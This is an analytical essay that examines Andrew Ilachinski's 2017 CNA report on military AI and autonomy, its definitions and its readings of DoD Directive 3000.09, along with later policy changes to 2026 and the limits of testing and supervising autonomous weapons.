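# Andrew Ilachinski on autonomous weapons policy, human control and DoD Directive 3000.09

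## Ilachinski's 2017 report and its definitions of autonomy

Andrew Ilachinski is a physicist and operations analyst at CNA, a not-for-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that works for the US Navy and other government bodies. According to CNA's profile *Andrew Ilachinski*, he pioneered the military use of agent-based models in research, which are simulations in which each soldier or vehicle follows a few simple rules and their interactions determine the course of the battle.

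Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, surveyed artificial intelligence and robotics for the Navy and the wider Department of Defense (DoD). He set out to identify the technical problems that more autonomous weapons would bring and to propose studies that military analysts could carry out. The report gives CNA's opinion and has no standing as official policy. In it he identified four gaps:

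1. Commercial and academic laboratories produce new AI far faster than the Pentagon can buy it, since a purchase took 91 months on average from the first study of options to initial operational use.
2. The Pentagon underrates how unpredictable autonomous systems are, above all in changing surroundings and in company with other autonomous systems.
3. There is no agreed conceptual framework for autonomy that would connect theory, design, testing and operations.
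4. Engineers design unmanned systems apart from the planners who decide how forces will use them, and the planners still think in terms of human crews.

Ilachinski expanded the report's executive summary in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (Ilachinski, October 2017) and updated the whole report in *Artificial Intelligence* (Ilachinski, 2020). CNA (2020) introduced the later paper with a warning that AI becomes far riskier as problems get messier, as they do in real military operations. Ilachinski also presented CNA's podcast *AI with AI*, on AI, autonomy and their military uses, with his colleague David Broyles. The podcast directory Chartable lists an episode from early 2023 on the Pentagon's revision of its autonomous weapons directive.

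Of the four gaps, the lack of a framework for autonomy affects policy most directly, because nobody can apply a rule about autonomous weapons without knowing which weapons it covers.

### Automated and autonomous

Ilachinski borrows his definition of artificial intelligence from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who describes it as the effort to make machines intelligent, where intelligence is whatever lets a thing function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. An "intelligent system" applies AI to a particular kind of problem. An autonomous system is an intelligent system that can devise its own courses of action and choose among them to achieve a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and its situation. Its designers intend it to handle events that nobody programmed or foresaw.

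An automated system may run with little or no human involvement, but it has a fixed set of scripted responses and usually works in structured surroundings that do not change. A supply vehicle that follows a surveyed route and brakes when its sensor detects an obstacle is automated. If the vehicle finds that a bridge on its route is gone, works out that the river is low enough to ford two miles upstream, and goes that way, it has begun to meet Ilachinski's standard for autonomy.

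Ilachinski concludes from his definitions that autonomous systems are "inherently, and irreducibly, artificially intelligent robots". Most of this conclusion is already in the definitions, because he defines autonomous systems as a kind of intelligent system and intelligent systems as applications of AI. The word "robot" adds only a body with sensors and moving parts. The claim does set a high bar for what counts as autonomous. He writes of the benefits that autonomous systems will bring "if and when" they arrive, which suggests he does not think any are in service yet.

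It is hard to say how demanding Ilachinski's definition of autonomy is. He concedes that no objective boundaries separate automatic, automated and intelligent systems. He classes self-driving cars and many military weapons as automated, although a car in city traffic meets plenty of situations that its programmers never listed. He also criticizes the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, for giving only a "cursory" definition of autonomy in its 2016 study, although the definition he reports is nearly the same as his own.

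A machine can be autonomous, in the sense that it operates without any human intervention, and still be so simple inside that some people will call it automatic. Ilachinski notes that a system's complexity is separate from how much human control it is under, but he does not keep to this distinction.

### The three classes of human involvement

Ilachinski adds a classification for weapons, based on how much control people retain. He attributes it to DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons with autonomous functions.

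A semi-autonomous weapon, with a "human in the loop", engages only targets that an operator has selected. A supervised weapon, with a "human on the loop", selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, with the "human out of the loop", selects and engages targets with nobody supervising it or able to intervene if it fails.

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines autonomy differently. Its glossary calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. This includes, as a subset, supervised weapons, which an operator can override. Ilachinski notes that the directive's categories overlap, but he explains that one system may have parts working in different modes at different stages of a mission. That may be true of some systems,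 but he misses the plainer point that the Pentagon still counts a weapon under constant human supervision as autonomous.

The "loop" labels and the phrase "fully autonomous" don't appear in the 2012 directive or in the version with the administrative changes of May 2017. The labels are common shorthand in writing about military robots, but they can mislead because the ones at either end don't quite match the official categories.

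Ilachinski's definition of an autonomous weapon requires that nobody can intervene, a condition the directive does not contain. He describes a semi-autonomous machine as one that stops after each task and waits for approval, but the Department of Defense counts many weapons that do not wait for approval as semi-autonomous. Its definition includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided that crews follow procedures meant to ensure that the only targets in the seeker's view are ones a person has already chosen. A person makes the decision before launch, and there may be no human involvement afterward.

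The glossary also defines "target selection" narrowly, as the determination that a target is to be engaged. A weapon therefore remains semi-autonomous as long as a person decides which targets to attack, even if a computer finds, tracks, identifies and ranks them and times the shot. As a result, a system with advanced AI can count as semi-autonomous while a crude homing device counts as autonomous. Under Ilachinski's general definition, these classifications would more likely be reversed.

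### Two weapons under three tests

Two weapons in the report illustrate how much these definitions differ. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries its own warhead. After launch, it searches a chosen area for enemy radars and, if it finds one, dives into it. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. It can detect, track and fire at them by itself, because an attack may leave a crew no time to aim, but people supervise it and can stop it.

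| Test | Harpy | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| Can it compose its own courses of action? (Ilachinski's "autonomous system") | No, it is automated | No, it is automated |
| Does it select and engage targets with nobody able to intervene? (Ilachinski's "fully autonomous") | Yes | No, it is supervised |
| Can it select and engage targets once activated? (the directive) | Yes, it is autonomous | Yes, it is autonomous and human-supervised |

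The Harpy entry is open to argument because the directive does not say how specific a "specific target group" must be. An officer who sends a Harpy over a known air-defence site has arguably selected such a group, the radars there, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. But a Harpy sent to search a wide area for any radar that switches on chooses a target that no person has selected, so that use fits the autonomous class much better.

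Ilachinski classifies the Harpy inconsistently. He lists it among human-supervised weapons, with the human "on the loop". Three pages later he uses it as his example of a weapon with the human "out of the loop", and says it is the only operational weapon of that type. He repeats the example when discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term used in United Nations talks, which he defines as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. On the next page he writes that "there are no existing autonomous weapons". The executive summary calls the Harpy the "only possible exception", a wording Ilachinski kept in October 2017.

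Two meanings of "autonomous" explain most of this. If the word describes what a weapon does, the Harpy is autonomous and was already in service when Ilachinski wrote. If it describes a capacity to understand a situation and devise a response, the Harpy falls well short, because it looks for radar signals that fit preset criteria. In that second sense, the statement that no autonomous weapons exist is defensible. Ilachinski also calls the Phalanx and similar defences examples of "supervised autonomy" and, in the same sentence, says that they act "automatically, not autonomously". The two descriptions are consistent because the word changes meaning partway through the sentence.

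This does not justify his statement that no autonomous weapons exist. It comes a page after he defines LAWS by what they do, so readers will naturally apply that definition, under which his own example contradicts the statement. He then relies on the same claim in discussing the law, where he says that such weapons have no legal or ethical precedent.

The two meanings also don't explain why the Harpy appears among supervised weapons, because an operator's ability to call off an attack doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. That entry looks like a mistake in compiling the list, which is imprecise in other places too. It includes the Taranis, a British prototype that, by Ilachinski's own description, may engage a target only when mission command authorises it, and the X-47B, an American prototype that he describes only as able to take off, land and navigate by itself.

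### Ranking autonomy on a scale

Another way to settle the matter would be to ask how autonomous a system is, rather than whether it is autonomous. Engineers have tried this since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed ten levels in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles.

At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. From there the human's part shrinks to being told afterwards, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. (Ilachinski prints the same description for levels 6 and 7. In the usual version, level 7 has the computer act and then always inform the human.)

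The scale distinguishes a weapon that fires only when somebody agrees (level 5) from one that fires unless somebody objects (level 6), which is a real difference. Ilachinski objects that the number leaves out the mission and the surroundings, a criticism he applies to all such scales. A robot that needs no help in an empty warehouse and one that needs no help in a crowded street could both be rated 10. He adds that the middle levels tend to be vague and that placing a system on them requires subjective judgment.

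In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing the scale into separate ratings for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A drone may fly itself while people make every decision about what it attacks, and separate ratings avoid averaging these two different things into a single grade. The ratings still omit context, though, because they describe only the machine and its operator, not where they are or what they are trying to do.

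The Defense Science Board went further in 2012 and advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. By Ilachinski's account, the Board objected that levels do not help engineers decide what to build. It also objected that they draw attention away from how people and machines work together in every autonomous system, and that overlooking this leads to brittle designs.

The Board sketched a three-part framework in place of levels. The first part covers who is using the autonomy, since a mission commander and the operator of a single vehicle need different things from it. The second covers when in a mission the machine takes over, because the right amount of autonomy for landing may be wrong for targeting. The third lists trade-offs to warn developers about drawbacks they might not expect. For example, a system tuned to perform superbly on the missions its designers foresaw may fail badly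 on one they did not. Ilachinski likes the direction but admits that the framework is only a starting point, with even less detail than the main alternative.

That alternative is ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that dates from 2004. ALFUS brings the context back in by scoring a system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from human operators. Assessors can then combine the scores into one figure, in effect a weighted average. If *M*, *E* and *H* are the three scores and the weights *w* add up to one, the result is

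*A = w₁M + w₂E + w₃H*

The result depends on the weights, and ALFUS has no objective method for setting them. In a hypothetical case, a patrol drone scores 3 for mission, 3 for environment and 9 for independence, while a ground robot scores 6, 7 and 4. With equal weights, the robot scores higher overall, at about 5.7 to 5. Changing only the weights, to half for independence and a quarter for each of the others, puts the drone ahead by 6 to 5.25.

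Ilachinski credits ALFUS with covering more than the physical machine, including at least a rough idea of the mission, being usable in many fields and representing more than a decade of work towards a common standard. His criticisms are more serious. The framework has no standard way to break a mission into tasks. Its three axes, with ten grades each, yield 1,000 possible levels, more than anyone could tell apart in practice. It also treats more autonomy as better, though he points out that a robot under direct remote control may be better at bomb disposal than an autonomous one. In that case, ALFUS would rate the less effective option higher, and the same could well be true for decisions about whether to fire.

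These criticisms are sound, but they also apply to Ilachinski's own use of "in", "on" and "out of the loop", a three-step scale that ranks weapons by human involvement alone. By his own argument, this scale needs the context he finds missing from the ten-step ones. A Phalanx whose crew has two seconds to object and a slow-flying drone whose operator has twenty minutes are both "on the loop", though the drone's operator has a much better chance of stopping a mistake.

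### What a policy definition has to do

Given all this, the directive's plain test can look crude. There is a good case for it all the same.

A policy definition has a narrower purpose than a research definition. Officials use it to decide which weapons need extra approval, and they must decide before formal development begins, when nobody can observe the finished machine. They can usually tell from a proposed weapon's design and intended use whether it will select and engage targets after activation, but specialists may disagree for years about whether it will "understand" its surroundings. A contractor who wanted to avoid scrutiny could always claim that its product was merely automated, and under Ilachinski's definition that claim would often be correct.

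The functional test also focuses on what endangers people. A simple seeker that mistakes a civilian radar for a military one does the same damage as a sophisticated seeker that makes the same mistake. The test also covered existing weapons from the start. By Ilachinski's assessment, a rule for machines that compose their own courses of action would have covered no weapon that existed in 2017, not even the Harpy or the Phalanx.

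The directive's functional definition puts very different machines in one class. It groups a gun that reacts to anything fast and incoming with a future system that learns from experience, which will be much harder to predict and test. Ilachinski's definition captures this difference, so it suits his argument about testing better than it suits a rule on approvals. Another weakness of the functional definition is that a person who approves a computer's list of targets with hardly a glance has still formally selected them, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous.

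The Pentagon kept a functional definition when it reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. The directive again defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it again included weapons that an operator supervises.

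## What Directive 3000.09 requires and how Ilachinski read it

Who has to approve a weapon depends on its intended use and on whether it meets the Pentagon's definition of autonomous. Meeting that definition doesn't by itself make a weapon forbidden.

### The rules of 2012

The Department of Defense's policy in the 2012 directive fills less than two pages. Paragraph 4.a requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Paragraph 4.b requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may fire).

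Paragraph 4.c lists three uses that need only the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing approvals:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons may apply any kind of force, including lethal force. If the weapon is on an unmanned vehicle, its design must ensure that it doesn't start choosing its own targets when the radio link fails.
2. Human-supervised weapons may select and engage targets, other than people, to defend a manned base, ship, vehicle or aircraft against attacks that are very fast or very numerous.
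3. Autonomous weapons may apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example through some forms of electronic attack.

Any other use falls under paragraph 4.d and needs senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

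An enclosure to the directive lists what reviewers must check. Before development, they look at whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, whether the weapon will finish an attack in the time its commander intends (or else break off or ask for instructions), how the design limits failures, what tests the developers plan, and what a preliminary legal review found. Before fielding, they need demonstrated results and a full legal review. The deputy secretary of defense could waive these requirements, except the legal review, for an urgent operational need.

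Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of a sentry gun that selects intruders by itself, even if it defends a base and a guard supervises it, because its targets are people. A drone that hunts tanks without supervision also needs senior review. The directive doesn't prohibit either weapon.

### "Prohibits" and "not strictly forbidden"

In a note in his executive summary, Ilachinski writes that the directive "expressly" prohibits the use of lethal fully autonomous weapons. He repeats the claim, about "lethal fully autonomous robots", in his discussions of autonomy and of LAWS. A page after the last of these statements, he mentions a "subtle caveat", quotes paragraph 4.d, and concludes that development of LAWS is "not strictly forbidden" if the appropriate leaders authorise it.

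His conclusion is right and the three earlier statements are wrong. The word "prohibit" doesn't occur anywhere in the 2012 directive.

According to its introductory sentence, the list of permissions in paragraph 4.c identifies the weapons that go through the ordinary approval procedures. Paragraph 4.d sends the rest to the three officials. The only item in the list that covers unsupervised autonomous weapons mentions only non-lethal force, so a reader who takes the list as complete will mistakenly infer that such weapons may not use lethal force. "Subtle caveat" is too weak a description of paragraph 4.d, since a whole enclosure explains how the officials should decide.

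Ilachinski could have defended the weaker claim that the directive prohibits lethal unsupervised weapons without senior approval. It tells the commanders in charge of US operations not to use weapons outside the three listed categories "without specific approval", so they cannot use a lethal unsupervised weapon until the officials approve it. Under an express prohibition, no official could approve one.

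The correction is incomplete. It mentions only development, while the note in the executive summary is about use, which officials' approval before fielding also makes possible. Because the correction appears on page 212, someone who reads only the executive summary will come away believing that the directive imposes a ban.

In the note, Ilachinski also describes the banned weapons too broadly, as those that, once activated, may select and engage targets without further human intervention. That description fits the Phalanx gun, which ships may carry under paragraph 4.c without senior review.

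Many others have made the same mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that, contrary to "a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit the development or employment of LAWS. According to the briefing, senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing such weapons or already has them, but have said that the country may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

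### Two smaller misreadings

On page 211 Ilachinski writes that autonomous weapons "may only" apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Neither the directive nor his own version of the sentence sixty pages earlier includes "only", which turns a permission into a limit. The directive's actual restriction is narrower: unsupervised autonomous weapons can skip the senior review only if they use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. He also treats the rule about lost radio links as absolute, though paragraph 4.d lets senior officials approve a semi-autonomous weapon that doesn't meet it.

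Paragraph 2.b exempts cyberspace systems, unarmed unmanned platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance from the entire directive, so neither the human judgment standard nor the senior review applies to them. Ilachinski mistakenly attaches this list to the sentence permitting non-lethal force, which makes the items look like exceptions to that permission alone.

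This matters most for mines, which go off without any further decision by the person who laid them. They would arguably meet the definition of an autonomous weapon if the directive covered them. Other rules govern mines, including a treaty protocol that Ilachinski mentions by way of the Pentagon's law of war manual.

His point about the exclusion for unarmed platforms is stronger. Citing a 2015 Army War College study by J. Caton, he points out that a malfunctioning automated convoy truck can injure a bystander just as an errant weapon can. This is a fair warning about a gap in safety policy, but a directive about the decision to use force is an odd place to fill it.

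### Human judgment and meaningful human control

The judgment standard can't require a person to approve every target, because it applies to autonomous weapons, which by definition select targets without further human input. No autonomous weapon could meet such a requirement.

The directive's standard requires human involvement in the decision to use an autonomous weapon, but not manual control or a human in the loop. In a paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the conditions in which the weapon will be used and decide to deploy it, after which it may operate on its own.

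The British group Article 36 proposed the rival standard, "meaningful human control", and wanted it to apply to individual attacks. The difference matters when a commander, for example, learns that a tank column is hiding in a valley with no civilians nearby and sends in a loitering munition that will search the valley for four hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. She has judged the target, the place, the duration and the risk, and the Pentagon's reviewers could reasonably find that level of judgment appropriate.

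Someone who insists on meaningful control over each attack would ask what happens when refugees on tractors enter the valley in the third hour. If the commander can't find out about them or can't call the weapon back, she has little control over that attack, however careful she was at launch.

"Meaningful human control" and the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" are closer than their supporters sometimes suggest, because "meaningful" needs as much interpretation as "appropriate". Ilachinski summarises a 2016 document on ethical design from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that recommends meaningful human control and calls for audit trails, good information for operators and predictable behaviour. The directive requires feedback on system status and controls that trained operators can understand, which serves some of the same ends. Supporters of the two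 phrases disagree mainly about whether a person must keep some control over the weapon after launch.

In note 692 Ilachinski remarks that "human control", without "meaningful", also appears in the directive. It appears once, in the glossary entry for semi-autonomous weapons, where "human control" over the choice of targets keeps a weapon in that class. The phrase helps classify weapons but places no requirement on autonomous ones, and its use is not evidence that the Pentagon had already accepted part of the rival standard, "meaningful human control".

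### What the operator is for

Ilachinski borrows a useful way to think about this from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre distinguished three roles that a person can play in selecting and engaging targets, sometimes all at once:

- As an essential operator, the person does something that the weapon needs in order to complete an attack effectively.
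- As a moral agent, the person makes value judgments about force, such as weighing the chance of destroying a target against the harm to bystanders.
- As a fail-safe, the person can change or stop the attack if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

Ilachinski lists these roles under semi-autonomous weapons and doesn't apply them to the directive's standard. Doing so makes the standard clearer.

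Directive 3000.09 does not protect the role of an operator whom a weapon needs to complete an attack. That need depends on how the weapon is engineered, and the Pentagon is free to remove it.

The directive protects the human's role as moral agent most, since weighing harm against military advantage is a large part of judgment over the use of force. But the person may do this weighing before launch, for a whole area and period, and need not repeat it for each target.

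The directive partly protects the fail-safe. Operators must have clear procedures to switch functions on and off, and a weapon that can't finish an attack in the intended time must break off or ask for further input. The second safeguard depends on the weapon detecting that it can't finish in time. Paragraph 4.a does not require that someone watch the weapon or that the radio link hold, and the Pentagon does not require human supervision of every autonomous weapon.

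### How flexible should the standard be?

The case for flexibility starts with weapons like the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. When a missile is seconds away, requiring a person to approve each shot would get the crew killed without protecting any civilians. The officer who decided where the ship would sail and when to switch the gun to automatic exercised far more judgment than a sailor who has two seconds to press a button.

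An August 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends the word "appropriate" by arguing that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. It also argues that a rigid rule could backfire by encouraging designers to add an approval step that operators click through, and that the standard applies alongside testing, legal review and the three officials' approval.

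The problem with the standard is that the Pentagon sets no minimum level of human judgment, so an outsider can't show that a weapon falls short. The officials who decide what is appropriate belong to the institution that wants the weapon. Paragraph 4.a also requires only that a design *allow* people to exercise judgment, which it can do even if a hurried staff exercises very little. Paragraph 4.b covers the people, but it requires "appropriate care", which relies on the same vague word.

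The objection is the stronger of the two arguments, but it doesn't rule out flexibility altogether. The Phalanx shows that the right level of judgment varies, which is a reason not to fix one level for everything, but the Pentagon could still set a minimum. It could, for instance, require that a person always set limits on area, time and type of target, which the Phalanx would easily satisfy. Requiring that someone can always intervene would limit the usefulness of autonomous weapons much more, because one of their main attractions is that they could work where the enemy jams communications.

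### What changed in January 2023

Ilachinski noted in 2017 that the directive would expire in 2022. A clause in the original text would have made it expire then unless the Department of Defense reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current. Four months after his report appeared, the department issued an amended version without the clause and described the changes as administrative.

The Department of Defense went further in its January 2023 reissue of the directive but kept the structure: the judgment standard in almost the same words, a list of exempt uses, and two-stage senior review for all other uses.

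| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Who approves fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
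| Supervised defence that needs no senior review | Manned bases; manned vehicles, ships and aircraft | Also defence by networked weapons located elsewhere, and defence of deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver for urgent need | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no stated exception |

The 2023 directive loosened the rules mainly by widening the exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons. The 2012 exemption covered only weapons that protected staffed bases or crewed platforms. A supervised weapon that protects a drone boat is now exempt too, as long as it engages equipment and not people.

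The revised directive drops the 2012 statement that the deputy secretary couldn't waive the legal review. This change matters less than it seems to, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews of the weapons they acquire.

Other changes tightened the rules. A weapon must now keep its attacks within the geographic area, as well as the timeframe, that its commander intends. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if developers change its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings so substantially that it goes beyond what the officials approved. If a weapon doesn't need the review, its program office must document why, and a working group can advise program offices on whether a weapon needs one.

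The glossary also defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class, such as one model of tank. The 2012 text did not specify this. Under the current text, a Harpy that searches a wide area for any enemy radar is therefore clearly autonomous.

The phrase that Ilachinski pointed to in note 692 is no longer in the glossary, which now refers to "operator control". The directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The addition of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, matters more. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. That strengthens the fail-safe role, at least for weapons that use AI, though the principle doesn't require a person to do the deactivating.

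### The policy in late 2026

Congress has not banned these weapons either, but it has required more information about them. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary of defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver.

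The Trump administration has pressed for fewer restraints on military AI. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. On February 27, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's safeguard on weapons ruled out something that Pentagon policy allows with senior approval. It would have added little if the directive had banned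 fully autonomous weapons, as Ilachinski first told his readers.

On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, by Liang's account, directs the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the broader aim was to speed up AI adoption across the military and the national security agencies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the existing definitions. No new version of the directive was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

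Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use autonomous systems on a larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials had set deadlines for the new command, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would set minimum requirements for the judgment standard, which currently has none. Most of the provision's wording comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced. The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would write the senior review into law. It would also require systems to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes that enable manual control, and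 keep records of how they selected targets. These conditions would protect Scharre's fail-safe much more firmly than any version of the directive has. They could also rule out weapons meant to fight beyond radio range, depending on how strictly officials read "supervision".

The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it leaves more of the detail to the department. Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would get through Congress. Unless Congress puts the judgment standard into law, the Pentagon can rewrite or drop the standard by issuing a new directive. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon only to tell the defence committees and give its reasons.

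## Whether testing can secure human control

Officials who approve an autonomous weapon and commanders who use it depend on tests to learn whether people can control it. Directive 3000.09 requires verification that engineers built the system correctly, validation that it is the right solution to the problem, and trials under realistic conditions. Ilachinski argued that the Pentagon couldn't perform these tests.

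### The tests Ilachinski thought the Pentagon couldn't perform

Ilachinski describes a "basic dichotomy" between the directive and test practice, and he stresses a few phrases to show it. Tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is conduct of the whole system that its designers did not foresee. Weapons must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". Tests must also be thorough enough for the possible consequences of an unintended attack or "loss of control of the system". In his view existing practice made no allowance for any of this, for four reasons:

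1. An autonomous system has more possible internal states than anyone could check.
2. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, so testers would have to cover every combination of system and environment.
3. Its parts interact in ways that produce new behaviour, which existing tests are too coarse to deal with.
4. Its usefulness depends on how far operators trust it. Trust is not a trait of the machine, so closed, scripted trials can't measure it.

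To illustrate the first reason, suppose a drone's software responds to 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether satellite navigation works and whether another drone is nearby. These conditions can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, and a computer running 1,000 tests a second would need about 35 years to try them all. With ten more conditions, it would need nearly 36,000 years.

The four reasons closely follow a list by Pentagon engineers in a working group on testing autonomy. The department published the list in June 2015. Ilachinski credits the group in the body of his report but not in the executive summary or the conclusions, where the criticism reads as his own.

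He also stretches two of the clauses. In the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the sentence on robustness mentions loss of control "to unauthorized parties", but Ilachinski omits those words. They refer to hacking or capture, which is a different problem from a machine behaving unexpectedly. Other passages mention loss of control without that qualification, so his broader reading is possible. The clause that ties tests to the consequences of failure comes from the guidelines for senior review and doesn't apply to weapons exempt from that review.

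### Weapons that keep learning

A weapon that keeps learning after it is tested may no longer behave as it did when tested. Ilachinski therefore called for periodic retesting and recertification, at intervals that depend on the system's history and mission experience. He admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to set them.

In this discussion, Ilachinski doesn't mention that the 2012 directive already required new tests after any change to a weapon that had passed its initial operational trials. Testers had to check that critical safety features still worked, identify any new operating states and test each of them. This rule suits software updates because engineers know when they have installed one, but a weapon that adjusts itself on every mission would need new tests after every mission.

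The simplest solution is to prevent learning in the field. Engineers can use mission data to train a new version and test it before installing it. But the weapon then can't learn during a mission, and Ilachinski considered that ability essential to autonomy.

### Why supervision may not fill the gap

Ilachinski doubted that anyone could rely on an operator to stop a weapon in time if tests had missed a fault. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out why, and decide which command will correct it. If that takes ten seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second will have travelled half a kilometre.

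The problem gets worse when one person watches many machines. Ilachinski uses a scheme that M. Lewis published in 2013, which ranks tasks by how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots act independently, effort grows in proportion to their number. An operator who gives each of 60 machines ten seconds sees each one only once every ten minutes. If each robot's actions depend on what the others do, effort grows faster than the number of robots. In one study of robots that worked together to push boxes, operators soon had little time for any other task.

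If a swarm can coordinate itself and needs only a single order, such as to search an area, giving orders takes the same effort however large the swarm is. But this doesn't reduce the work of checking its targets. If the swarm selects 60 targets, a person who wants to check each one still has to make 60 checks.

Ilachinski also claims that AI involves a "fundamental tradeoff" between a system reaching a given level of performance and people understanding how it does so. His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. As Ilachinski explained in October 2017, AlphaGo trained on about 30 million moves from human games and then played itself several million times. None of its programmers knew the rules by which it chose its moves.

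The trade-off is too strict as an either-or choice, because how much understanding people must give up for better performance depends on the task. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and ranked them with a function that people had written by hand. Its designers understood this method, and it still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

But the two matches support his doubts about supervision. One of AlphaGo's moves startled Lee so much that he left the room for 15 minutes, but it turned out to be strong. Kasparov marvelled at a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue that looked very human, but one of the machine's designers later suggested that a programming bug had caused it. If a world champion can mistake a bug for insight, an operator with a few seconds to decide may well make the same mistake.

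Operators may not need to know how a machine works inside if they can predict what it will do. Ilachinski cites a 2012 study by P. Walker and colleagues in which communication delays made a foraging swarm perform worse, but an operator's ability to predict the swarm's behaviour could reduce this effect.

### Complex systems and "normal" accidents

Ilachinski's doubts rest on his view of autonomous weapons as complex adaptive systems. Such a system has many parts that interact and adapt, and nobody can tell how the whole will behave just from the rules for its parts. For example, simple robots can gather scattered objects into piles without having any rules about making piles. Ilachinski applies the idea to single vehicles as well as swarms, because a vehicle's sensing, navigation, planning and targeting software react to one another and to the surroundings.

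Ilachinski uses Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* to explain how surprises become disasters. Perrow sorted systems by whether their parts interact in simple or complex ways and by how tightly the parts depend on one another. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast, operators can't isolate a failed part, and there is little slack for correcting mistakes. Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in tightly coupled systems with complex interactions, meaning they are bound to happen sooner or later. Ilachinski says that autonomous weapons "inarguably" belong in this group.

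He illustrates the theory with the crash of a DC-10 airliner at Chicago's O'Hare airport in 1979. Slats on the left wing, which help an aircraft fly slowly, retracted, and two warning systems failed. Investigators concluded that a qualified crew could have kept control after any one of these failures, but that together they left the crew too little chance to recognise and prevent the stall.

The crash is a good example of tight coupling. Ilachinski summarises the theory as one in which seemingly unrelated faults coincide. The crash is a poorer example of that, because all the failures followed from the loss of one engine assembly. Engineers can look for a shared cause like that and design around it.

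Perrow's theory also does not predict how often accidents will happen. A weapon that hits the wrong target once in ten missions and one that does so once in a million could both be prone to normal accidents, but an official would have good reason to approve only the second. Ilachinski goes further than the theory supports when he writes that sufficiently complex systems are "guaranteed" to behave unpredictably. He concedes elsewhere that researchers have no agreed definition of complexity or emergence.

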